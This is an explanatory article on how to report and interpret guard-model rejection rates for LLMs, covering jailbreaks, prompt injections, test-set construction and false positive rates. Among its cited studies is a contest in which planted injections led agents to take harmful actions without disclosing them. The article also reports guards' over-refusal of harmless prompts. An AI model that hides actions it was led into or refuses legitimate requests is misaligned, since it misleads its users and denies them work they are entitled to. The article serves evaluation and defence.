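# Rejection rates of guard models on adversarial safety tests: how to report and interpret them

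## What a guard model does and what its rejection rate counts

A guard model, which many researchers call a "guardrail model", is a classifier that labels a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe so that the surrounding system can block the unsafe ones. Companies run guard models alongside large language models, which generate the text in chatbots and AI assistants. A language model usually has its own safety training and refuses many dangerous requests, but people keep finding ways around that training. A guard model gives the operator a separate check that requires no change to the main model.

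Developers often sum up a guard's strength with its rejection rate, the share of harmful test prompts that it flags. For example, they might report that a guard "rejects 99% of adversarial prompts". Adversarial prompts are test prompts designed to evade safeguards.

### Where the guard sits and what it receives

An operator can place a guard before the main model, after it, or both. An input guard checks the user's prompt, and if it flags the prompt, the user gets a stock refusal instead of an answer. An output guard checks the main model's response and can withhold it. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of guards, adds a third position inside the main model, where a guard reads internal signals while the model runs.

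*HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks of each position. An input guard can reject a request before the main model generates an answer, but it can use only the prompt. An output guard can catch harmful text that came from an innocent-looking prompt, but the user has to wait for the whole response. A guard that reads internal signals needs access to the main model's workings, which customers of a closed commercial model do not have.

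Current guards differ in which of these jobs they do. HaloGuard 1.0, from July 2026, checks only prompts, and its model page, *HaloGuard1 Gen 0.8B*, recommends pairing it with a separate check on outputs. Granite Guardian 4.1, which IBM (2026) released in April 2026, checks both inputs and outputs, as does NVIDIA's *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b* (2026). Qwen (2025), Alibaba's AI team, built Qwen3Guard in two variants. One classifies complete prompts and responses. The other checks the prompt and then the response token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), so the operator can cut an answer off midway. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage system. A probe that needs little compute checks the internal activations of Anthropic's model Claude on all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier.

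Some guards need information beyond the conversation. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* presents a guard that classifies content against a policy the operator supplies, so its verdicts depend partly on how well that policy is written. The comparison in *UniGuard* (2026) includes a guard for agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. That guard examines the record of an agent's steps, which may show a harmful action even when the opening request was ordinary.

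### From a score to a verdict

Guards typically compute a harmfulness score *s* for each item and compare it with a threshold *t*, as Min and colleagues note. The guard flags the item when *s* is greater than *t*. Lowering *t* makes the guard flag more harmful items and more harmless ones.

Sometimes the threshold is implicit in the rule that turns a guard's output into a verdict. *DARWIN* (2026) gives the rules its evaluation used for six guards. For Google's ShieldGemma, the rule compares the probability that the next word is "Yes" (unsafe) with the probability that it is "No", which amounts to a threshold of one half on p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)). For YuFeng-XGuard, a guard from 2026, any code from its list of policy risks counts as unsafe.

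Qwen3Guard labels content as safe, controversial or unsafe, and the operator chooses how to treat controversial items. Strict mode flags them and loose mode lets them pass. Qwen tested the largest version in both modes using F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that were right. On the Aegis prompts, F1 was 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On the ToxicChat prompts, loose mode scored higher, at 82.8 compared with 68.9 for strict mode.

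Evaluators add another step when they convert a guard's free text into a verdict. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran 1,445 prompts once through each of ten guards and used a set of rules to parse their varied output formats. Two of the guards sometimes produced harmful content instead of a verdict. A guard that does this has failed, but a poorly designed parser could still find a word like "unsafe" in the text and record a success.

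The version matters as well. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists four generations of Meta's Llama Guard between 2023 and 2025, so "Llama Guard" alone does not identify a model. New versions can appear faster than that. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a guard that the company Sangfor put into production on 30 March 2026. Its developers then trained six more versions on threats that got past it between April and June, so a rejection rate for the March model would not describe the later ones.

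### Harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections

Developers train guards for different kinds of bad input, and three of them turn up under the word "adversarial" or close to it.

A harmful request is an undisguised request for something the policy forbids. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a forbidden request past a model's safeguards. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material that an AI system processes, such as a web page or an email, to divert the system from its user's task. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in an injection of this kind.

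A guard that is good at detecting one kind of problem can be useless for another without being defective. A guard for harmful topics has nothing to flag in an injected instruction to forward a file, because the instruction contains nothing violent or obscene. A guard that detects tricks may correctly pass a blunt request for a dangerous recipe, since the request contains no trick. Wang and colleagues describe the original Llama Guard as a model for detecting the toxicity category of a prompt, and Meta's Prompt Guard as a filter for jailbreaks and injections. Stepanov and Smechov (2026) gave their Opir guards separate tasks for unsafe content, toxicity and jailbreak detection. Other developers combine the jobs. *WildGuard* covers both direct requests and jailbreaks, and reports separately on whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal.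 IBM trained Granite Guardian to flag hateful language, invented facts and attempts to break through a model's safety controls.

The categories can also differ between the main model's inputs and its responses. Qwen3Guard has a "jailbreak" label for inputs only. Under Qwen's policy, the guard classifies a response by the harm in it, regardless of the trick that produced it.

### The four outcomes

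Each test item is either harmful or harmless, and the guard either flags it or lets it through. That gives four possible results:

| | Guard flags it | Guard lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful item** | correct rejection (*A*) | miss (*B*) |
| **Harmless item** | false positive (*C*) | correct pass (*D*) |

With the letters standing for counts, the basic rates are:

- rejection rate = *A* / (*A* + *B*)
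- miss rate = *B* / (*A* + *B*), which is one minus the rejection rate
- false positive rate = *C* / (*C* + *D*)

Statisticians call the rejection rate recall or the true positive rate. Some papers report the miss rate instead. Young calls it the false negative rate, and Wang and colleagues call it the "pass guardrail rate" for an input guard.

In a worked example that the software company Red Hat published in September 2026, its engineer Rob Geada ran a small classifier on a benchmark of jailbreaks, injections and ordinary prompts. The classifier blocked 82.3% of the prompts it should have blocked, which is its rejection rate, and let through the other 17.7%, which is its miss rate. It allowed 97.7% of the prompts it should have allowed, for a false positive rate of 2.3%. Its accuracy was 88.9%, but that figure combines the results on harmful and harmless prompts, so it depends on how many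 of each the test contains. The rejection rate counts only the harmful prompts, so a guard that blocked everything would score 100%.

### Why the rejection rate is not one minus the attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attack goals achieved against a whole system, as decided by a judge, meaning a person or program that looks at the result and rules on whether the attacker obtained something harmful. A guard with a 99% rejection rate might seem to leave an attack success rate of 1%. But the guard is only one of the obstacles. Wang and colleagues define success as a conjunction: the guard allows the exchange, and the main model still produces harmful content. For an input guard and one try per prompt, it follows that

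attack success rate = miss rate × share of passed prompts that yield a harmful result.

The second factor can be anywhere from zero to one. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, nine attack methods succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct 23.7% of the time on average without a guard. With Llama Guard added, 70.4% of the attacks got past it, but only 22.7% succeeded. Reading the miss rate as the attack success rate would overstate attack success threefold. Crediting the guard with the 77.3% of attacks that failed would be a worse mistake, since 76.3% failed without it.

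In the same benchmark, Prompt Guard rejected none of the 315 prompts in a multilingual set, and 4.4% of them succeeded. It also rejected no attempts by a method that spreads its request over a conversation, and 91% of those succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found something similar with a simple statistical filter. It blocked none of 100 plainly harmful requests, yet attack success was only 7%, the same as without the filter.

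What a guard's pass rate counts depends on whether the guard checks prompts or responses. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, moving Llama Guard from the input to the output lowers its pass rate from 70.4% to 22.5%, although attack success barely changes, from 22.7% to 22.5%. Only harmful responses can count as passes for an output guard, so every refusal by the main model lowers the guard's pass rate. Developers who use guards in both positions may report the result for either stage or for the two combined. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports input and combined results separately. For one main model, its system flagged 93.1% of jailbreaks at the input and 93.9% when a flag on either the prompt or the response counted.

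Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured what share of a system's refusals come from its guard. A guard's block replaces the model's answer with a fixed message, so they could count the guard's blocks and the model's own refusals separately. On disguised requests, one guard blocked 28 to 30 prompts per 100 and the model refused another 34 to 44, which makes the guard's share 41–45%. The guard's share was zero when the harmful content arrived through a channel it does not read, and 99% when the evaluators gave it the plain request behind the disguise. No deployed guard is given the plain request, so a rejection rate from that last test could not carry over to real use.

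A prompt can also get past both the guard and the model but be of little use to the attacker, because disguising the request has made the answer worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, tested this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, for instance in mathematics, and then using eight jailbreaks to get answers. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%. That protection is weakening as models become more capable. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found an average loss of 33.1% for the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort. An operator with a capable model should therefore not count on the disguise to make the answer useless.

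The attack success rate can also be higher than the miss rate. Attack success is counted per goal, and an attacker may send many prompts for the same goal, only one of which has to work.

The rejection rate is still a reasonable measurement. Measuring it requires no judge, and for a guard that reads only prompts, it does not depend on the main model the guard protects. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model blocked between 96% and 98% of prompts in three classes of attack, and the figures were identical for two different main models. Attack success is closer to what an operator cares about but harder to measure. In a sample of 618 responses, most of them chosen because they were hard for the automated judge to label, a human annotator counted 494 successful attacks, compared with 402 in the automated labels.

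### What 990 out of 1,000 says

Suppose a developer reports that a guard rejected 990 of 1,000 adversarial prompts. The rejection rate is 99% and the miss rate is 1%. These rates come from running one version of the guard, at one threshold, once on each prompt. The test contained no harmless prompts, so the bottom row of the outcome table is empty. The ten misses might have led to anywhere from zero to ten harmful answers, depending on the model behind the guard.

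Readers tend to take more from the figure than that:

- The guard would stop 99% of the attacks that people actually send. This assumes that the 1,000 prompts resemble those attacks.
- Ordinary users will rarely run into a wrongful block.
- The guard's underlying rate is 99%, not 98% or 99.5%, and an attacker who keeps trying will keep failing.
- It would do as well on attacks unlike anything in its training data.
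- Someone who studies this particular guard, and revises each prompt after seeing how it responds, would fare no better than the fixed list did.
- A guard that scores 99% is better than a rival that scores 95%, even if the rival's developer used other prompts and another threshold.

Any of these may be true of a given guard. The count of 990 is compatible with all of them being false.

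## How adversarial test sets are put together

How closely test prompts resemble real attacks depends on how they were gathered. Most guard tests use a static test set, which is a fixed list of prompts written without looking at how the guard being tested responds. The people building the set choose a policy and harm categories, collect plain requests for each category, and turn some of the requests into adversarial prompts. They then label and filter the prompts, remove duplicates, and decide how many of each kind to include. These decisions can change a guard's rejection rate by tens of percentage points.

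### Choosing a policy and collecting requests

Whether a prompt counts as harmful depends on the policy used to judge it. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) started from the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, and had the language model GPT-4 condense them into one summary. Using that summary as a guide, they wrote by hand requests that they judged would break laws or widely held norms. The list, published in February 2024, has 510 of these "behaviours", of which 400 are text only and 110 include an image. They cover seven subjects, including cybercrime, misinformation and harassment.

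The choice of subjects limits the rejection rate a guard can reach. Of the 400 text behaviours, 100 ask a model to reproduce copyrighted material. A guard whose policy does not mention copyright would let all of these through, so its rejection rate on the text behaviours could not exceed 75%.

Compilers also reuse items from earlier test sets. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. The team wrote 55 of the harmful behaviours themselves and took 18 from AdvBench, a list published in 2023, and 27 from HarmBench and a related competition. They made sure that each behaviour was distinct and that a model could carry it out in text, because many earlier lists contained duplicates and impossible requests.

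Lists written by researchers tend to make the harm obvious. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that AdvBench and HarmBench rely too heavily on overtly alarming wording to faithfully represent what real attackers write. Filtering makes the harm even more obvious. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed their candidates several times to remove or alter requests that many people would make for good reasons. Code for encrypting files, for example, is useful to security developers as well as to criminals. This filtering makes the labels more reliable but also removes the ambiguous requests that a guard has to judge in real use.

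Answers to some of the listed requests would also give an attacker very little help. One of the HarmBench researchers took 20 random items from each of three sets and spent ten minutes trying to answer them with Google. The researcher could answer 50% of the items from AdvBench, 55% of those from MaliciousInstruct, and none of the HarmBench items that came with their own background material. A rejection rate gives blocking an easily searchable request the same weight as blocking one whose answer would give real help.

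All of these lists consist mainly of plain requests, despite names like AdvBench. They become jailbreak tests only when someone applies an attack to them. Running a guard on the unmodified lists measures how it handles harmful requests, so developers should not call the result a rejection rate on adversarial prompts.

### Turning requests into adversarial prompts

Some compilers collect jailbreaks that people share online. *Do Anything Now* (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts between December 2022 and December 2023 from prompt-sharing websites, existing datasets and screenshots on social media. It counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way or posted them on a site devoted to jailbreaks. On that site, users voted on how well each prompt worked against ChatGPT.

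A collection of published attacks contains ones that people really tried, whereas a hand-written list may include some that nobody has used. But the collection overrepresents attacks that worked on ChatGPT at the time, and it leaves out any that nobody was willing to publish. Attackers with a serious purpose have good reason to keep a working method private.

Other compilers have a language model write the prompts. *WildGuard*, from June 2024, describes a pipeline that covers 13 harm categories. The researchers listed specific topics in each category, and GPT-4 wrote requests on those topics. The pipeline then rewrote both harmful and harmless requests as adversarial prompts, using tactics extracted from real users' conversations. The test set began with 1,725 prompts, each with a model's response.

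Generated prompts take little work to produce and cover every category, but they share the blind spots of the tools used to make them. The WildGuard pipeline looked for tactics in conversations from large chat logs that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged, so a tactic that always got past the filter would not have reached the test. The prompts are also spread fairly evenly, with 22 to 31 adversarial test prompts in each named category, though real users have no reason to divide their attacks this way.

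Red-teaming contests, in which participants compete to break AI systems, produce many attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest in which 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They tried to plant prompt injections that would make an AI agent take a harmful action without mentioning it in its final answer. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

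Contestants want to win and get feedback on their attempts, so their attacks can be better than those of a researcher filling in a list. These contestants could also see the conversation that the injection would enter and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Because they chose their own targets and could try as often as they liked, a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results.

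### Labelling

If a test labels harmless prompts as harmful, a guard loses points for classifying them correctly. The WildGuard researchers had three people label every item independently. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful, 0.50 on whether a response was harmful, and 0.72 on whether a response was a refusal. The researchers used the majority label and dropped items on which no two annotators agreed. They then had GPT-4 label the set and manually inspected the items where it disagreed with the annotators. The procedure is careful, but a majority label doesn't show that an item had a clear answer.

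Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of policy. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports an audit in which some of WildGuard's labels flipped under a different set of harm rules. The flips occurred mainly in borderline requests, harmless prompts that contain alarming words, and responses that begin with a refusal but then comply. According to the audit, many of the flips reflect differences in definitions and thresholds, not simply annotation mistakes.

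In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) checked the labels on a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts against the text of a policy. Chu and colleagues had written the prompts to violate the usage policies of major AI providers, ten in each of 16 categories. The models that Chu and colleagues tested complied with 31% to 52% of the prompts without any jailbreak, and with 80% to 94% in some categories, so either those models were very unsafe or many of the prompts were not harmful.

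Chouldechova and colleagues took the ten prompts on political activities and compared each with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time of the original study. It forbade performing or facilitating political campaigning and lobbying, including the production of campaign materials for specific demographic groups. They reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Prompts | Main reason |
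|---|---|---|
| Clear violation if answered | 1 | asks how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages |
| Borderline | 7 | most ask whether the model *can* do something, or leave out details that would settle the matter |
| Clearly not a violation | 2 | too unspecific to act on; the model Llama 3 replied by asking for more information |

One of the borderline prompts asks for campaign materials without using the word "political", and Llama 3 took it to be about marketing.

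A guard that flags only the clear violation has a rejection rate of 10% on these ten prompts by the published labels, even though it makes no mistakes on the three prompts whose status is clear. A guard that flags all ten scores 100% by the same labels, although at least two of its flags are false positives. The audit covers only one category of one test set in detail, so it gives no error rate for other tests. Chouldechova and colleagues also found similar problems in the adult content category, where some prompts ask only about how adult content businesses operate.

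Even a few wrong labels matter when a developer reports a rejection rate as high as 99%. If 30 of 1,000 prompts labeled harmful are actually harmless, a guard that rejects 990 of the 1,000 must have wrongly rejected at least 20 harmless prompts. A guard that judged all 1,000 correctly would score 97%.

### Keeping only the attacks that worked

Test-set compilers often discard attacks that never succeeded, since these seem to be poor tests. Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,679 attacks by sampling up to nine for each pairing of model and scenario from the 8,648 that succeeded in their contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a benchmark of 4,700 attacks from an earlier public competition. Its compilers first applied a stricter automated judge, then took up to five attacks for each pairing of model and target behaviour.

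This selection makes the test set harder than the full set of attempts it came from. During the contest, 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, but when Dziemian and colleagues ran the 2,679 selected attacks against it, 45% succeeded. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 0.5% to 2.5%. These are attack success rates for the models themselves, not miss rates for a guard, but the same selection affects any guard test that reuses the prompts. Some of the original successes were partly luck, and many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model.

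The difficulty of the set also depends on which models the attacks had to work on, so two sets of "proven" attacks from the same year can differ greatly in difficulty. None of the selected attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 that had worked on Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks on the weaker models make up most of the benchmark.

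The set becomes outdated as developers release new models. Only 16% of the selected attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the drop is due to selection, because the benchmark includes attacks chosen for having worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but none chosen for having worked on Gemini 3 Pro. New models also vary, and 35% of the attacks worked on Kimi K2 with its reasoning mode off, which was not in the contest either.

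Popular jailbreaks can become outdated much faster. Chao and colleagues tested one that had been a favourite on a community website. It succeeded on 90% of their behaviours against Vicuna, an open model, and on none against Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They thought OpenAI had probably patched the weakness because the prompt was so well known. Flagging this prompt still counts fully towards a guard's rejection rate, even though the attack was already failing against three of the four models in 2024.

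Old attacks still make up a large part of recent guard tests. In Young's evaluation, published in November 2025, 500 of the 935 harmful prompts were jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023. *AprielGuard* (December 2025) also included user-shared jailbreaks and the WildGuard data in its adversarial benchmarks. Old attacks are still worth testing because people can still send them, but a high score on them is weak evidence of how well a guard handles new attacks.

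### Removing duplicates

If a test repeats the same attack many times, a guard earns many points for recognising one idea. How much repetition the test's compilers remove depends on what they count as a duplicate. Dziemian and colleagues removed an attack only if another had identical text and targeted the same model and scenario. They later found a group of 63 successful attacks, all from one participant, that followed one template with minimal changes. The WildGuard pipeline is stricter and removes generated requests whose wording overlaps too much, but it would keep two differently worded requests for the same thing.

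Duplicates can also appear when an evaluator combines several sets. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, audited 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total and found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets. All the duplicates were harmless, such as common instructions and email headers.

Some test sets share material, so good results on both are not independent evidence. AprielGuard's developers used a collection of user-shared prompts as one benchmark, and also used a jailbreak set that takes its jailbreaks from that collection. Similarly, a guard run on both JailbreakBench and its source lists is tested on some of the same behaviours twice.

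### Fixing the mix

The last decision is how many prompts of each kind to include. The final WildGuard test has 413 plain harmful requests, 341 adversarial harmful prompts and 945 harmless prompts. (The paper's larger total of 5,299 annotated items covers three labelling tasks and is about three times the number of prompts.) When a rejection rate is calculated over all the harmful prompts in this test, 55% of them are therefore undisguised requests. In Young's test, by contrast, 700 of the 935 harmful prompts come from two collections of jailbreaks.

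Fomin measured two of Meta's guards separately on each kind of attack, so his results show how much the mix matters. The figures are rejection rates in percent:

| Kind of attack | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 97.4 | 36.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9 | 48.5 |
| Indirect prompt injections | 27.4 | 37.3 |
| Attempts to extract a secret | 15.2 | 100.0 |
| Sets that mix several kinds | 38.8 | 54.5 |

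Llama Guard is far better at recognising harmful requests, and Prompt Guard 2 is better at everything else in the table. That fits what Meta built them for. An evaluator who combines harmful requests and jailbreaks into one figure has to weight them, and if *h* is the share of harmful requests, then

combined rejection rate = *h* × rate on harmful requests + (1 − *h*) × rate on jailbreaks.

With 80% harmful requests and 20% jailbreaks, Llama Guard scores 0.8 × 97.4 + 0.2 × 28.9 = 83.7%. The same calculation gives Prompt Guard 2 a score of 39.1%. Other mixes give very different results, even though neither guard has changed:

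| Harmful requests / jailbreaks | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 83.7% | 39.1% |
| 55 / 45 (as in the WildGuard test) | 66.6% | 42.0% |
| 20 / 80 | 42.6% | 46.1% |

The ranking reverses in the last row. The two guards tie when harmful requests make up about 24% of the test. Fomin's data are close to that point, with 920 harmful requests and roughly 3,000 harmful jailbreak prompts. Pooling them with every prompt counted equally would put Prompt Guard 2 ahead by one percentage point, and a reader who saw only the pooled figures would think the guards were nearly interchangeable.

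A developer could produce an even more flattering figure by testing on only one kind of attack. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 100% of the more than 10,000 extraction attempts, so a developer could truthfully report that it "rejects 100% of 10,000 adversarial prompts". But every attempt was meant to get a model to reveal a password, and Fomin put the same system prompt (standing instructions to the model) in front of each one.

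Stating the share of each kind of attack does not fully solve the problem, because prompts in the same category can differ as much as prompts in different ones. Fomin also built his own classifier and tested it on each dataset after training it on the others. It flagged 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench, both of which he counts as harmful requests. Swapping one dataset for the other could therefore change the score by 48 percentage points without changing the stated share of each kind of attack.

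## Why a rejection rate needs a false positive rate beside it

A guard that blocks every prompt has a 100% rejection rate. Geada's tutorial for Red Hat includes such a guard, a two-line program that always returns "BLOCK", to warn developers against testing only on risky prompts.

Some real guards come close to this. Fomin tested a prompt injection detector from Deepset that flagged 99.8% of harmful requests, 96.6% of jailbreaks and over 99.9% of indirect prompt injections. It also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts, which would make almost any product unusable. A detector from ProtectAI flagged only 4.2% of the harmless prompts but caught just 8% of the indirect injections.

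A low false positive rate also proves little by itself, because a guard that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero. Min and colleagues ran three guards on 1,805 harmless prompts. Llama Guard flagged 33, GradSafe 3 and JBShield 1. The researchers attributed the lower counts to more permissive detection rules and did not conclude that GradSafe and JBShield were better guards overall.

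### How the threshold trades one rate for the other

Let the rejection rate *R*(*t*) be the share of harmful items that score above the threshold *t*, and the false positive rate *F*(*t*) the share of harmless items that do. Lowering *t* can raise either rate but never reduce it. Plotting *R* against *F* for every *t* gives the ROC curve, which runs from flagging nothing (both rates zero) to flagging everything (both rates 100%). For a guard that scores at random, the curve is the diagonal *R* = *F*, and the better a guard separates harmful from harmless items, the further its curve rises above that line. A rejection rate published alone gives the height of one point on the curve but not its horizontal position.

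Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, measured several points for one guard. They trained the language model Llama-3-8B to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and tested it on nine sets of prompts and responses. The average results were:

| False positive rate | Rejection rate |
|---|---|
| 15.3% (default threshold) | 76.9% |
| 5% | 46.0% |
| 3% | 32.2% |
| 1% | 13.8% |

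With reasoning switched off, the guard was less accurate at the default threshold than with reasoning on. But at a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 40.0% of harmful items, almost three times as many as with reasoning on. Which version is better therefore depends on how many false positives the operator will accept.

Chegini and colleagues traced the drop to the way reasoning pushes the guard's scores towards zero or one, even when the guard is wrong. A threshold high enough to let the harmless items through therefore also lets through most of the harmful ones. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports the same problem in a guard that checks text and images. That guard gave 99.8% of items a score of almost exactly zero or one, and at a false positive rate of 1% its rejection rate fell to about a tenth of its usual level.

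Some guards have no adjustable threshold at all. An operator can instruct a general-purpose language model to answer "safe" or "unsafe", and each wording of the instructions then gives a single point. Fomin tried four wordings with Llama-3.1-8B on 10,054 prompts, without changing the model itself:

| Instructions | Indirect injections flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 11.0% | 1.4% |
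| Mention indirect injection by name | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Include three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Assign the role of "security analyst" | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The second wording is better than the first on both counts, so an operator has no reason to use the first. The fourth wording flagged 40.6% of the ordinary instructions in one harmless set and 91.1% of the emails in another, so an email assistant behind this guard could read hardly any mail. Someone who saw only the middle column would think the fourth wording was by far the best.

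### Comparing guards at the same false positive rate

A guard with both a higher rejection rate and a lower false positive rate than another on the same prompts is better at those settings. Usually, though, the guard that catches more attacks also flags more harmless prompts. In that case, readers can't tell from the published rates whether it is a better guard or just a stricter one.

Setting both thresholds to 0.5 does not solve this, because the same score can mean different things in different guards. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained one prompt injection detector five times, changing only the random seed. The threshold that gave the best F1 on their validation data was 0.01 in one run and 0.904 in another.

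A fairer comparison fixes the false positive rate first:

1. Choose the highest false positive rate the operator can accept, for example 1%.
2. Run both guards on the same harmless prompts, and set each guard's threshold so that it flags that share of them.
3. Run both guards on the same harmful prompts with those thresholds, and compare the rejection rates.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports rejection rates at a false positive rate of 1%, because a guard that screens every output of an agent's tools handles far more harmless outputs than injected ones. It sets the threshold on the same harmless items it uses for testing, and acknowledges that this favours the guards. *PromptShield* (2025) found that Meta's original Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of injections at its default threshold while flagging about 3% of harmless prompts, and argued that no provider would want to block that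 much legitimate use.

Fomin's results show how much matching can change. He compared his own classifier with Prompt Guard 2, first at his classifier's default threshold and then at a threshold that gave both guards the same false positive rate. The figures are rejection rates in percent:

| Kind of attack | Prompt Guard 2 (0.4% false positives) | Fomin's classifier, default (6.8%) | Fomin's classifier, matched (0.4%) |
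|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7 | 69.7 | 45.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5 | 71.2 | 20.4 |
| Indirect prompt injections | 37.3 | 66.7 | 20.5 |
| Attempts to extract a secret | 100.0 | 79.2 | 11.5 |

At the default threshold, his classifier leads in three of the four rows. When the false positive rates are matched, it leads only on harmful requests. It does much better against Llama Guard, which flagged 3.0% of the harmless prompts. With its own false positive rate also at 3.0%, his classifier caught 55.6% of jailbreaks, compared with 28.9% for Llama Guard, but only 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 97.4%.

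These tests did not compare Llama Guard and Prompt Guard 2 at the same false positive rate. Lowering Prompt Guard 2's threshold until it flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts, as Llama Guard did, would leave its rejection rates the same or raise them. The rates at its default threshold may therefore understate how well it would compare with Llama Guard at an equal false positive rate.

Developers sometimes report the area under the whole curve instead, which is the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. This avoids choosing a threshold, but as Shire and Kim point out, the area gives every part of the curve equal weight. Most of the curve lies at false positive rates that no operator would accept.

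### Which harmless prompts to test

A false positive rate depends on the harmless prompts used in the test as much as a rejection rate depends on the attacks. Evaluators mainly use two kinds of harmless prompts. The first is ordinary traffic, such as real chat logs or everyday instructions. The second is prompts that look dangerous, which test for over-refusal, the wrongful refusal of legitimate requests. OR-Bench and the widely used XSTest are both sets of this second kind. XSTest contains prompts with alarming words in innocent contexts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

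*PGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba about a guard of that name, also tested several existing guards on both kinds. These are false positive rates in percent for prompts, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode:

| Guard | Alpaca | WildChat | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.43 | 13.02 | 12.88 | 7.71 |
| WildGuard-7B | 0.62 | 5.47 | 1.07 | 8.64 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 0.24 | 10.32 | 7.65 | 0.30 |

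Alpaca consists of simple machine-written instructions, and WildChat consists of real conversations with ChatGPT. Both count as ordinary traffic here, yet Qwen3Guard's false positive rate is 30 times higher on WildChat. Some of that difference may arise because real chat logs contain some harmful requests. If any were left in the test, correct flags on them would count as false positives.

WildGuard flags far fewer XSTest prompts than YuFeng-XGuard but far more OR-Bench prompts, so which guard looks better depends on the over-refusal set used. A low flag rate on one set therefore doesn't show that a guard avoids over-refusal. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) concludes that its guard has no over-refusal tendency because the guard flagged only 4.80% of harmless XSTest prompts, which is too broad a conclusion to draw from one set.

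The best harmless test prompts for an operator resemble those its own users send. At its default threshold, Fomin's classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of a set of everyday instructions and 17.4% of a set of company emails. The overall false positive rate of 6.8% describes neither an instruction-following chatbot nor an email assistant, and it would change if he added more emails.

Guards are especially prone to flagging harmless prompts from people who work on security. Shire and Kim collected 872 harmless prompts on security-related topics from public sources and wrote another 600. A detector with an F1 above 0.98 on the usual test data flagged about a third of the 872 public prompts. The labels seem sound. Two annotators checked 200 of the 1,472 prompts and disagreed about whether a prompt was harmless in only one case, and the first annotator had rejected only three.

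Shire and Kim then tried every threshold for three detectors. None reached an F1 of 0.95 on the usual test while flagging 10% or less of the public security prompts. Training the detectors on similar harmless prompts almost eliminated false positives on the prompts Shire and Kim had written, but most of the false positives on the public prompts remained. For the same reason, a low false positive rate on an over-refusal set that the guard's developer wrote is weak evidence of a low rate on other harmless prompts. Shire and Kim also warn that they chose these prompts to provoke mistakes, so the rates do not estimate how often a guard would block ordinary users.

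Evaluators also differ in what they count as a false refusal. Alotaibi and Ahmed counted every harmless prompt that got no answer, whether the guard or the main model was responsible, because the effect on the user is the same. With their guard model in place, 26 of 100 harmless prompts went unanswered. The main model alone refused 8, so the guard added 18. On OR-Bench their figure with the guard was 35%, whereas Min and colleagues found that Llama Guard flagged 2.2% of the OR-Bench prompts they used. The two results come from different samples and count different things, so the gap between them is weak evidence of a difference between the guards.

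The main model's own refusals can account for most of the measured false positive rate. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) added a safety mechanism to several models and measured refusals of harmless but alarming prompts before and after. One model refused 32% of them both times, so the mechanism had not raised the rate. Without the earlier measurement, the mechanism would have seemed responsible for all 32%.

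### What a flag means when attacks are rare

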